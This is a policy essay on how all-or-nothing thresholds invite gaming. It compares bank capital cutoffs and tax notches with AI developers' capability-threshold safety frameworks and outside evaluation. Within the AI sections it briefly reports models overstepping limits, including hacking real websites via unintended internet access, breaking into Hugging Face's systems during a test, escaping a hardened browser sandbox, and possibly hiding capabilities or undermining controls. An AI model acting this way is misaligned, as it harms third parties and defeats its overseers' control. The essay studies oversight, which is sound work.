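# Cliff-edge incentives and threshold gaming at AI capability triggers

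## How an all-or-nothing trigger changes the behaviour of those it judges

A common way to control a risk is to set a threshold and decide in advance what happens when someone crosses it. US regulators do this with banks that run short of capital. Developers of advanced AI do it in their own safety policies, which commit them to adding stronger safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Deciding early means nobody has to invent a response in the middle of a crisis. But anyone near the threshold has a reason to end up on a particular side of it, and some ways of getting there do not reduce the danger.

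Banks are a clear example. A bank's capital is roughly the owners' stake, which absorbs losses before depositors or the public insurance fund do. The capital ratio is that stake divided by the bank's assets, which regulators may weight by risk. If two banks each have $1 billion of risk-weighted assets, and one has $80.1 million of capital while the other has $79.9 million, their ratios are 8.01 and 7.99 percent. The difference is $200,000, about the size of one bad loan to a small business.

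Under *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) applies to US national banks, the first bank is "adequately capitalized" if its other ratios are also high enough. The second is "undercapitalized" and faces requirements and restrictions that the first does not. It has 45 days to file a plan for restoring its capital, and any company that controls it must guarantee the plan. The regulator restricts its asset growth and must approve certain kinds of expansion. The bank also loses access to brokered deposits (money that middlemen place with banks on behalf of savers), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026).

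A bank just above the 8 percent minimum still faces restrictions, because banks must also hold a buffer on top of it. Its dividends are limited once it is less than 2.5 percentage points above the minimum, and within 0.625 points it can pay out nothing. So neither of the two banks can pay a dividend, and the real rule is somewhat less abrupt than an 8 percent line alone would be.

The 8 percent line is a trigger, a rule that attaches a set consequence to crossing a stated line. Except for the dividends, it is also a cliff edge, a trigger whose consequence arrives all at once at the line, so a tiny difference in the evidence changes a great deal. The favourable side is where the consequence does not apply, which for a capital ratio is above the line.

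Now suppose that the second bank got to 7.99 percent by writing off $150,000 of a doubtful loan, and that a careful accountant could equally have defended waiting another quarter, which would have put the bank just over 8 percent. Shading means choosing, among defensible readings of the evidence, the one that lands on the favourable side of the line. It need not involve any false statement, and an outsider looking at one loan can rarely object. Across many banks, shading may become visible as clustering, with more cases just on the favourable side of the line, and fewer just on the other, than a smooth distribution would give. A supervisor who sees 7.99 percent and lets it pass is practising forbearance, which means choosing not to apply a consequence that the rule or the facts call for.

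### A small model of shading

A toy model with invented numbers can illustrate how far from the line a firm will go to avoid it.

A firm's honest evidence falls a distance *g* on the wrong side of the threshold. If the firm reports it unchanged, the consequence is a loss of *C*. The firm can instead shift the reported evidence by a distance *s*, at a loss of *ks*²/2. The shift is squared because a small one takes a single arguable choice, while a large one takes many strained choices and a growing risk of exposure. The constant *k* measures how hard the evidence is to shift. It is high for a figure that leaves little to argue about and low where the decision-maker has a lot of interpretive discretion (room to choose what the evidence means for the threshold).

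Moving part of the way costs something and saves nothing. Moving beyond the line costs more and saves nothing extra. So the firm moves by exactly *g* or stays put, and it moves when

*kg*²/2 < *C*, which is the same as *g* < √(2*C*/*k*).

Let *C* = 18 and *k* = 4. Then √(36/4) = 3, so firms close any gap smaller than 3. Closing a gap of 1 costs 2 and closing a gap of 2 costs 8, both less than the 18 at stake. Closing a gap of 3 costs exactly 18, so the firm is indifferent, and we assume it shades. Closing a gap of 4 would cost 32, so the firm takes the consequence.

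Suppose that without the rule, ten firms would fall in each unit of distance from the threshold. With the rule, the thirty firms within three units on the wrong side all report evidence right at the threshold. A plot of the reports then shows a gap three units wide, with thirty extra firms at its edge. Beyond the gap, the distribution is unchanged.

The width of the hole depends on the ratio of *C* to *k*. If the stakes rise fourfold, to *C* = 72, firms will close gaps of up to 6. They will do the same if the stakes stay fixed but the evidence becomes four times easier to bend, with *k* = 1. A rule-maker who raises the penalty to show that the rule is serious therefore widens the range over which firms will dodge it, unless the evidence also becomes harder to bend.

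The model also offers some reassurance. Firms far over the line do not shade, because it would cost them too much, so the rule still catches them. In effect, the trigger operates 3 units above its stated line. That may be tolerable if the danger rises gradually and whoever drew the line left some margin, but it is much worse if the line marks the point at which serious harm becomes possible.

The model leaves out a firm's uncertainty about where it stands relative to the threshold, staff who might object, and the benefits of being known as careful. A firm that gains customers or political goodwill by announcing that it has crossed the threshold faces a smaller *C*. *C* could even be negative, in which case the firm would have an incentive to cross the threshold rather than stay below it.

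### Notches

Economists have studied the same incentive in tax systems, where they call a cliff edge a "notch". The standard work, *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013), uses income tax records from Pakistan. There, a higher tax rate applied to a person's whole income, rather than only to the part above the bracket's edge as in most countries. For the self-employed, the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points at 300,000 rupees, so a person who earned one rupee over the threshold owed about 7,500 rupees more. Taxpayers in a range just above each notch could have both more money after tax and more leisure by earning less, so nobody who understood the schedule and could adjust freely would stay there.

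*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012), an earlier version of the paper, gives detailed results from about a million tax returns a year for 2006 to 2008. Among the self-employed, Kleven and Waseem found a sharp cluster just below every notch and a drop in numbers just above it. Larger jumps in the tax rate went with larger clusters. Even so, between 50 and 80 percent of the self-employed people in the losing ranges stayed there, as did about 90 percent of the wage earners. Kleven and Waseem attributed this to "frictions", meaning the difficulty of adjusting one's income, inattention and ignorance of the rules. People with more experience of filing returns were in these ranges less often.

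The range next to the cluster is empty in the toy model, but in real data it should only be sparse, because *k* differs from firm to firm and some firms never do the calculation. Frictions would probably protect a rule for banks or AI companies less than they protected Pakistan's treasury, because these organisations employ people whose job is to know where the thresholds are.

Clustering at a threshold can have other causes. Taxpayers like to report round numbers, and the notches sat at round numbers, so some of the clustering there could have come from habit rather than the tax. Kleven and Waseem corrected for this using similar round numbers where no notch existed. Then a 2008 reform let wage earners choose a schedule without the sudden jumps, and at the old notches both the heap and the gap beside it disappeared. That is fairly strong evidence that the cliff edge had produced them.

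A taxpayer can land below a notch by working less or by declaring less, and a cluster of taxpayers below the notch does not show which they did. For wage earners, Kleven and Waseem compared taxable income with the wages that employers had reported separately, which are hard to falsify. They concluded that about two-thirds of the response was a real change in earnings rather than misreporting.

### Four responses to a line

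Computer scientists have built the same distinction into models of "strategic classification", the study of how people behave once they know the rule that will sort them. In *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022), each person spends effort to change some of their visible features. Some changes make the person better qualified while others only appear to, and the judge sees only the end result. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people choose between gaming, improving and doing nothing, and gaming and improving differ in how much effort they take and how well they work. Its example of improvement is studying for an exam, which increases both the student's score and their knowledge.

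*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) shows that a rule based on a symptom of the outcome it targets can encourage improvement rather than gaming. The paper counts a rule as encouraging improvement if people's responses to it raise the true outcome on average, and a rule based on a symptom can do so when the easiest way to change the symptom is to change its cause. For example, a capital ratio is only an indicator of a bank's safety, but if selling new shares is easier than overstating the value of old loans, the bank will raise its ratio by becoming safer.

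For triggers it is worth separating four responses, because the judge and the line can change as well as the evidence.

The first is real improvement. The bank sells shares or keeps its profits, and it becomes safer, as the rule intends. An AI developer could also make a real change, by training a dangerous ability out of a model or deciding not to build the model. But the AI case is less clear, because a capability threshold usually exists to make sure that safeguards arrive in time, and a developer that adds them has accepted the consequence of crossing it.

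Shading changes the report without reducing the danger, so it defeats the purpose of the rule. A single favourable reading can still be innocent, because when the evidence really is split, that reading will sometimes be correct. A run of favourable readings near the threshold, with few unfavourable ones, is suspicious.

A firm can also accept the evidence and try to persuade whoever is judging it, and bank rules formally allow this. The first consequences of falling below 8 percent apply immediately, but the OCC will normally give the bank at least 14 days to respond before imposing further, discretionary measures. The bank can explain why a measure is inappropriate, propose a milder one or cite mitigating circumstances, and the OCC can then impose the measure, amend it or drop it. This process improves the rule when the bank supplies facts that the supervisor lacked, but if the bank only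 wears the supervisor down, the result is forbearance, and the rule fails even though the bank reported every number honestly.

Lastly, someone can move the threshold. In 2018 Congress created a simplified capital rule for small banks and let regulators set its minimum anywhere from 8 to 10 percent. They chose 9 percent, then lowered it to 8 in 2026, which they expected to make about 500 more banks eligible, according to the Congressional Research Service. The change itself added no capital to any bank. Such a change can still be justified, because rule-makers may learn that a threshold was in the wrong place. But moving a threshold defeats its purpose when it is done because somebody was about to cross it. Changes made for either reason can look identical from outside, and the timing is often the best clue.

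### The bank and the AI developer

In banking, different parties hold these powers. Regulators set the thresholds that sort banks into five capital categories, under a law Congress passed in 1991. The bank supplies the evidence, since its category normally follows from the financial report it files with its supervisor. That gives the bank room to shade its figures, but the supervisor can respond. It sends examiners, whose own report can change the category. A bank must also tell the OCC within 15 days of any event that would push it into a lower category. The OCC can treat a bank in unsafe condition more strictly than its capital ratio alone would require, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

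An AI developer holds nearly all of these powers itself. It writes the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards or further steps. It also runs most of the tests and makes the determination, the formal finding that a model has or has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research and development, which the company will consider met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold. Its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting a separate oversight trust. In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived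 from Lagging Indicators*.

OpenAI also sets its own risk tiers, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes deciding whether a model has reached one as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". According to its *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

In the toy model's terms, *k* looks low here. When Anthropic (2026) overhauled its policy in February, it wrote that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and that the science of testing models could not settle whether some models had crossed them. A bank's ratio also involves judgement, but a supervisor can recompute it. But Anthropic says it applied the safeguards anyway in such cases, and OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could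 not rule this out, which is the opposite of shading. Ambiguous evidence makes both shading and caution easier, and which one a company chooses will depend on what it stands to lose by crossing the threshold.

A bank benefits from being above its threshold, because more capital is safer, whereas an AI developer benefits when its model is below the threshold, because the consequence applies to more capable models. A bank that skews its results will therefore overstate its strength, and a developer that does so will understate its model's. Either can do this just by making little effort. A bank that does not look hard for bad loans will report a higher capital ratio, and a developer that puts little work into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, will report a weaker model. OpenAI says it addresses this by treating a single round of elicitation as a lower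 bound on what the model can do.

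## Four views on whether AI developers face the same pressure

Most people who follow AI safety policy agree that a company has a conflict of interest when it judges its own models, but they disagree about how much this matters and what to do about it. Some think developers are under the same pressure as a bank near its capital minimum and will skew their findings. Others answer that developers have so far used their discretion to be careful. A third group thinks testing is too crude to show whether a model has crossed a threshold, so decisions should rely on published assessments of overall risk instead. A fourth would keep the thresholds but have outsiders judge whether a model has crossed them.

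These positions are compatible, and several of the people below hold two or three of them.

### The pressure is the same

Zvi Mowshowitz writes a long-running newsletter on AI. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he expects that if a model technically crosses a company's threshold in a way that looks harmless, the company will "modify their threshold or find some other way to ignore this event". He would like companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because "you should expect rationalizations to occur as you rush to make releases". A company with mixed evidence and a launch next week will probably find the interpretation that permits the launch more sensible than it would have a year earlier.

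The best testimony for this view comes from Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the February 2026 rewrite of its policy. Under the old version, crossing certain thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept going, and he has described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. Brittney Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), treats this as the most revealing account of why such policies fail. Karnofsky also says he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He isn't a neutral witness on either point, since he is an employee and was arguing for dropping the commitments that created the pressure, but companies rarely volunteer that they face such pressure.

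Williams and Freund, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describe the same incentive from outside the company. They write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that Anthropic "was incentivized not to declare" the higher thresholds because these would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Gallagher works for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, and she argues mainly from what the companies have published. One of her cases is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project interprets OpenAI's framework as also requiring safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or hiding what it can do. The group accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them. Fortune (2026) reported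 that OpenAI rejected this interpretation but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Gallagher, OpenAI says that the extra safeguards apply only if a model can also work autonomously over long periods, but that it has no robust way to measure that ability.

Google's case depends on which model produced a test result. An update to the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3 scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had also done further safety evaluations. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers from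 this that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

xAI's case is the closest to that of the banks. Its framework barred the release of any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. One week after publishing that rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, saying the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent.

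A score of 49 against a limit of 50 looks a lot like a bank reporting 8.01 percent, but one model can't show a cluster, and xAI might have reached that score by training the model to lie less, which was the purpose of the rule. The coding model is better evidence for Gallagher's side, because xAI avoided the consequence by deciding what the rule covered.

In all three cases, the companies disputed which model the test score applied to or what they had to do in response, rather than the score itself. A bank can't easily do this, because someone else wrote the rule. Critics who look for shading only in the test results may therefore miss it.

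Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, from June 2025, criticizes the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint is that models often do well on tests of dangerous biological and cyber abilities, yet the companies call them safe without explaining why such results indicate safety. He also thinks the companies put too little effort into elicitation and publish too little for outsiders to tell how much difference this makes. The missing explanations don't prove that anyone shaded results, since the cause could be haste or secrecy, but they do mean that a reader couldn't detect shading if it had happened.

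Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers who fund billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns, so even a company that starts out caring about safety has to behave like one that doesn't. The law does little to counter this pressure. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion.

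### Developers have used their discretion cautiously

OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex also supports the companies' defence. OpenAI wrote in its safety report on the model that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold, but treated it as High anyway. A company set on shading its judgements to avoid the threshold would have classified the model below High, and could have defended that decision.

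Anthropic calls its practice of adding safeguards when unsure "a precautionary approach", and it did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

The strongest recent case is Astra, an OpenAI model that was still in development in the summer of 2026. "Critical" is the tier above High in OpenAI's framework. For cybersecurity, it means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of testing it "cannot rule out" that Astra was at this level. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding, the first time OpenAI had placed a model in the tier. The company said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release,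 and that the future would require "a willingness to slow down" when protections fall short.

The September finding is weaker evidence about OpenAI's character than the August announcement. By September, Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer. In the toy model, firms that far over the threshold don't shade. In August, OpenAI acted while it could still have argued for waiting.

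Even then, OpenAI's position was unusual. In July, its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The company's two-week pause in some of its training followed that incident, so it wasn't only a response to a threshold. Because OpenAI was under close scrutiny, it had more than usual to gain from being careful and more to lose if it was caught being careless. A developer near a threshold has less incentive to be careful when fewer people are watching.

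The public record probably also makes developers look better than they are. A company usually announces a decision to treat a model as over the threshold, but a decision that a borderline model falls below it may take up one paragraph of a long technical report, and few people will ever dispute it.

Anthropic says it could put its stronger safeguards in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". The pressure Karnofsky described came from higher thresholds, where the policy seemed to require a slowdown. The toy model predicts this pattern, with firms accepting the consequence when the burden is small and looking for a way out when it is large. If that is right, the critics and the companies could both be right, but about different thresholds. Astra fits this pattern less well, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports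 "great cost and delays" from the tighter security that summer, though the Hugging Face incident also accounts for some of that cost and delay.

The GPT-5.3-Codex case suggests another way to reduce the burden of crossing a threshold. A company that can decide what a threshold requires has less reason to deny crossing it. OpenAI's finding was cautious, and the company chose the less demanding of two interpretations of what that finding required.

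Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made "what seem like good decisions" so far about what to release and when. If a model were obviously dangerous but technically below a threshold, he would expect either company to act as if it had crossed. He no longer takes their policies literally "in either direction". He therefore trusts the people somewhat more than the rules, which is risky if the people change or the stakes rise.

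### Testing cannot place a model on one side of a line

Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that there may be no right answer about whether a model has crossed a threshold, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity". The argument so far assumes that there is an answer and that a company either reports it or doesn't. Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can't make a strong argument that they pose little risk. But passing those tests doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

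Near a capability threshold, honest people can disagree about which side a model is on, and replacing a biased judge with a fair one wouldn't settle the matter. If much depends on the answer, the rule attaches its largest consequence to the point where the evidence is weakest. The alternative is to assess the overall risk and publish the reasoning. Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that explains how a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the protections in place fit together, and assesses the level of risk. According to Williams and Freund, the reports also cover some models the company uses only internally and must explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead.

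Anthropic's incentives have also changed, because it can now report that the risk is high without committing itself to stop. In the toy model, *C* has fallen, perhaps close to zero, and a firm with nothing to lose by reporting honestly has no reason to understate the risk.

Banking offers some support for distrusting a single number. *How Well Capitalized Are Well-Capitalized Banks?* (Peek and Rosengren, 1997) examines the earlier capital ratios of New England banks that got into trouble between 1989 and 1993. It uses the threshold that US regulators later adopted for a "well capitalized" bank, which is capital of at least 5 percent of total assets. Four-fifths of the banks that failed had been above that threshold at some point in their last two years. At a third of the failed banks, the ratio fell by more than five percentage points in a single quarter, enough to eliminate all the capital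 of a bank at the threshold. Supervisors seem not to have relied on the ratio, since 122 of the 162 banks against which they took formal enforcement action had been above the threshold in the quarter before the examination that led to it.

One objection is that an assessment with no consequence may have no effect. A pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger serious. Williams and Freund doubt that people would react the same way if Anthropic reported unacceptable risk but defended deployment anyway. They still narrowly favour the new approach, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't have kept.

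A company also chooses whether to call its risk "low", and readers will draw conclusions from that verdict even if nothing in the policy depends on it. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because the August 2026 one contained "a lot of new information, some of it rather alarming", that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. He also complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections in the text without changing its conclusions. For example, part of the case for low risk is that the company would notice if its models were badly misbehaving. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic had run an evaluation in which its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times, and that it found out only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

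The new policy still has thresholds. It requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the model is "highly capable", which Williams and Freund call a very high bar, and Anthropic also deems the report "significantly redacted". A company that wanted to avoid outside review could try to stay below either of these new thresholds, and would itself decide whether it had.

### Someone else should do the judging

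Bank regulation moved in the opposite direction, from broad judgement towards fixed thresholds. In the 1980s US supervisors could already intervene early at a weak bank, but they often waited. Late in that decade the economists George Benston and George Kaufman proposed structured early intervention and resolution, which would sort banks into bands by their capital. Supervisors could act at the first shortfall, would have to act at a larger one, and would close a bank before its capital ran out. Congress included much of this in the 1991 law that created Prompt Corrective Action.

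People now cite banking as a model for AI because banks don't grade themselves. Benston and Kaufman took that for granted and criticized regulators who see a problem and do nothing. According to Peek and Rosengren, even after Congress acted, regulators set the capital levels lower than many of the law's early proponents, including Benston and Kaufman, had wanted. Benston and Kaufman's work therefore supports having outsiders judge AI companies, but it also warns that those outsiders can be too lenient.

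In Peek and Rosengren's data, 40 of the 162 troubled banks reported ratios below the "well capitalized" line before the examinations that led to enforcement, and 78 did after outside examiners had visited. These banks were in a regional crisis, and some would have fallen below the line that quarter anyway, so the examinations don't explain the whole increase. Still, Peek and Rosengren thought examiners might be one of the main reasons that banks cross capital thresholds at all.

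AI developers have no equivalent outside check. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. All of them are part of the company. Williams and Freund are sympathetic to Anthropic's new reports but say that the company will be "grading its own homework". Mowshowitz notes that the trust overseeing Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report but didn't.

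Gallagher goes further and doesn't want developers to write the rules either. An auditor who checks a company against a weak standard that the company wrote will probably pass it. Her model is financial accounting in the United States, where an independent board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. For AI, she points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private bodies to compete to develop tests for them. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued against detailed standards on the grounds that the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to know what those standards should be. Gallagher partly agrees, but doesn't think it follows that companies should write the standards.

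External testers have usually had access to a finished model for a short time before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is training a model or using it internally, and because much depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo wants evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees.

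Anthropic has pledged to allow this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same in September 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations in a pilot. Apollo is sending six people for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to tell the public what those limits are. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the arrangement as "much more restrictive" than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short but is glad it exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

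In its part of the pilot, Apollo examines whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. That is worth knowing, but OpenAI will still decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so the pilot won't show what happens when an outsider makes that decision and the company dislikes it.

The companies say they want more independent review. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release and support independent assessment. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic says it isn't committing to broader review now because no well-established organisations exist to carry it out. They reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by promising to use them.

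### Where they disagree

The camps are now rather mixed. Mowshowitz expects rationalisation but approves of most decisions so far. He has come to value the Risk Reports and wants outsiders on site. Anthropic defends its record, though its own policy lead has described the pressure that the critics worry about. OpenAI defends its thresholds but says it needs an approach that goes beyond them. Examining the narrower disagreements beneath these positions is more useful than asking which camp is right, because evidence can bear on most of them.

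1. Do those whom a threshold judges really shade? Karnofsky felt the pressure and thinks Anthropic resisted it. Gallagher thinks companies have visibly given in. There are few AI cases and thousands of banks, so the banks may be the better place to find out how often pressure turns into shading.
2. Do judges hold the line? Outside judging helps only if the outsider acts on bad news. Benston and Kaufman doubted that supervisors would do so without a law that forced them to.
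3. How much room does the evidence about AI leave? Anthropic found that years of work on biology couldn't settle the question, while a few weeks of testing settled it for Astra. Where there is little room, a plain threshold may work well enough.
4. Which way have developers used that room? The known cases of caution are real, but companies chose which ones to publicise, and caution may have been cheap in some of them.
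5. Do developers move the lines as models get close? Mowshowitz expects them to, and he accepts that a company should sometimes relax a rule that has turned out to be wrong. He wants the bar to be much higher when a model is about to cross.
6. Would a better design help? Williams and Freund see real value in published risk assessments, and Gallagher in standards that the companies don't write. If Hermle and Leicht are right about the money, a voluntary policy will give way once it costs enough, however well someone has designed it.

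## Whether banks gather just above the capital cutoffs

Thousands of US banks have reported their capital every quarter since the early 1990s, against cutoffs that have changed little. The reports show that some banks nudge their figures, mainly around the cutoff between the top two categories. But most banks hold capital well above every cutoff, and there is less direct evidence of clustering than most accounts suggest.

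### The five categories

Prompt Corrective Action uses several capital ratios at once. The broadest counts a bank's total capital. Another counts only Tier 1 capital, the part best able to absorb losses, which is mostly common shares and past profits that the bank has kept. Both divide by risk-weighted assets. The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by all the bank's assets, whatever their risk. These are the cutoffs as regulators first adopted them and as they stand in 2026, in percent:

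| Category | Original: total / Tier 1 / leverage | 2026: total / Tier 1 / common equity / leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10 / 6 / 5 | 10 / 8 / 6.5 / 5 |
| Adequately capitalized | 8 / 4 / 4 | 8 / 6 / 4.5 / 4 |
| Undercapitalized | under 8 / 4 / 4 | under 8 / 6 / 4.5 / 4 |
| Significantly undercapitalized | under 6 / 3 / 3 | under 6 / 4 / 3 / 3 |
| Critically undercapitalized | tangible equity of 2 or less | tangible equity of 2 or less |

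The original cutoffs still applied in 2005, when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) Office of Inspector General listed them in *Capital Provision Requirements Established Under Supervisory Corrective Actions*. The FDIC insures deposits and supervises many of the smaller banks. After the financial crisis, regulators raised the Tier 1 cutoffs and added a test for common equity, the core of Tier 1, but kept the total capital cutoffs at 10 and 8 percent.

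A bank has to pass every test to reach either of the top two categories, so one weak ratio is enough to drop it. Under the OCC's rule, a bank under a formal order to hold a particular level of capital can't count as well capitalized, however high its ratios. Small banks that choose the simplified rule skip the risk-weighted tests, including the 10 percent line, and count as well capitalized if their leverage ratio is above 8 percent. Just under half of the roughly 3,600 eligible banks had chosen that rule by June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

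For the others, being merely "adequately capitalized" means losing some privileges. Nobody orders the bank to do anything, and in that sense the Congressional Research Service is right that there is no regulatory penalty. But the bank needs a waiver from the FDIC to take brokered deposits, which well capitalized banks can take freely, and it faces limits on the interest it can offer depositors. A bank that has grown quickly on brokered deposits has to replace them as they fall due, and without a waiver it may run short of cash well before its capital is gone. IndyMac, a California lender that failed in 2008, faced this danger.

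The bank may also pay more for deposit insurance, and the group that owns it may have to give up businesses outside traditional banking, such as insurance. *Why reward-based banking rules work better* (Orozco, 2024) names access to these businesses as the main reason banks want to be above 10 percent. That sounds right for a healthy group with an insurance arm, but funding is probably more urgent for a bank in trouble.

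The incentive is the same whether we call this losing a reward or suffering a penalty. The bank is worse off at 9.99 percent than at 10, so the cutoff is a cliff edge.

Newer rules may have made the 10 percent cutoff less important to banks. A bank now needs 10.5 percent, the minimum plus a buffer, to pay dividends freely. A bank at 10.1 percent keeps its brokered deposits but still faces some limits on dividends. Some banks that used to aim for 10 percent may therefore now aim for 10.5, and older data may overstate how much the 10 percent cutoff matters today.

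### Most banks are nowhere near a line

It is easy to confuse clustering with something better documented, which is that banks manage their capital with the cutoffs in mind.

*Supervisory Discipline and Bank Capital Management* (Fissel, Jacewitz and colleagues, 2017) followed banks supervised by the FDIC from 1996 to 2014. The FDIC supervised more than half of all US banks, but these held only about 18 percent of the industry's assets. The study left out those with the best supervisory rating. It assumed that each bank has a target capital ratio, which it estimated from the bank's size, funding and type of lending. It also assumed that a bank closes some fraction of the gap between its actual ratio and its target each year. For example, a bank at 8 percent with a target of 10 percent would report 8.8 percent a year later if it closed two-fifths of the gap. The study then tested whether banks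 near a cutoff adjust at a different speed.

The average target was far above the regulatory minimum throughout. Average target and actual capital ratios both stayed between 8 and 12 percent of total assets, while a leverage ratio of 5 percent was enough for the top category.

Banks with smaller capital cushions moved faster toward their targets. Among banks below their targets in the crisis years of 2008 to 2010, the model's coefficient for speed was 0.07, indistinguishable from zero, for well capitalized banks with a cushion of six to eight points. It was 2.49 for well capitalized banks with a cushion of less than two points, and 4.38 for banks that were only adequately capitalized. The pattern before the crisis was similar but weaker.

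This suggests that bankers care about the cutoffs, though some of the effect could come from which banks survived. The method needs two consecutive observations of each bank, and a badly undercapitalized bank that doesn't recover soon tends to fail and leave the data. The banks that remain will therefore appear to have recovered quickly. Because the study uses reported ratios, it also can't distinguish a bank that sold shares from one that valued its loans more optimistically. It doesn't test whether there are more banks just above a cutoff than just below.

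Other figures confirm that most small banks were well above the 5 percent line. When the simplified rule for small banks was new, the Congressional Research Service looked at 5,078 banks that met the rule's conditions on size and risk. Of these, 4,440 had leverage ratios above 9 percent, 515 were between 8 and 9 percent, and 123 were at 8 percent or lower.

Large banks also keep their capital ratios some distance above the cutoffs. A review by the Banco Central de Chile (2025) cites 2019 figures showing that listed banks in OECD countries exceeded all their capital requirements by zero to nine percentage points, and by three on average. A bank with three points to spare has no reason to manipulate its ratio by 0.2 points. If there is clustering at 10 percent, it will be a small jump in the number of banks near the low end of a wide distribution, which a chart of average ratios would not show.

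### How to look for a jump

Economists usually test for such a step with a method from McCrary (2007), *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*. The method assumes that, without manipulation, a distribution may rise or fall as it passes a cutoff but should not jump there.

The test starts with a histogram with very narrow bars, drawn so that no bar straddles the cutoff. It then fits a smooth curve through the tops of the bars on the left, and a separate one through those on the right, giving the most weight to bars near the point of interest. Each curve yields an estimate of the height right at the cutoff. The size of the jump is the difference between the logarithms of the two heights:

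θ = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below).

If the curves put 60 banks between 10 and 10.1 percent and 40 between 9.9 and 10 percent, then θ = ln(60/40), or about 0.41. With no jump, θ is zero. A standard error for θ shows whether chance could plausibly have produced the difference.

McCrary tried this on two kinds of vote. In popular elections to the US House of Representatives from 1900 to 1990, where the winning side has no practical way to arrange a narrow margin, he found no jump at the point where a candidate wins. Votes within the House are different because members vote in public and can trade favours. Between 1857 and 2004, it was 2.6 times as common for a bill to pass by one or two votes as to fail by that margin. The smoothed estimate of θ was 0.52, more than six times its standard error.

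That jump may come from members changing their votes, from leaders not calling votes they expect to lose, or both. The test can't separate these causes. Applied to a capital cutoff, it also can't show whether banks got above the cutoff by issuing new shares or by valuing old loans generously.

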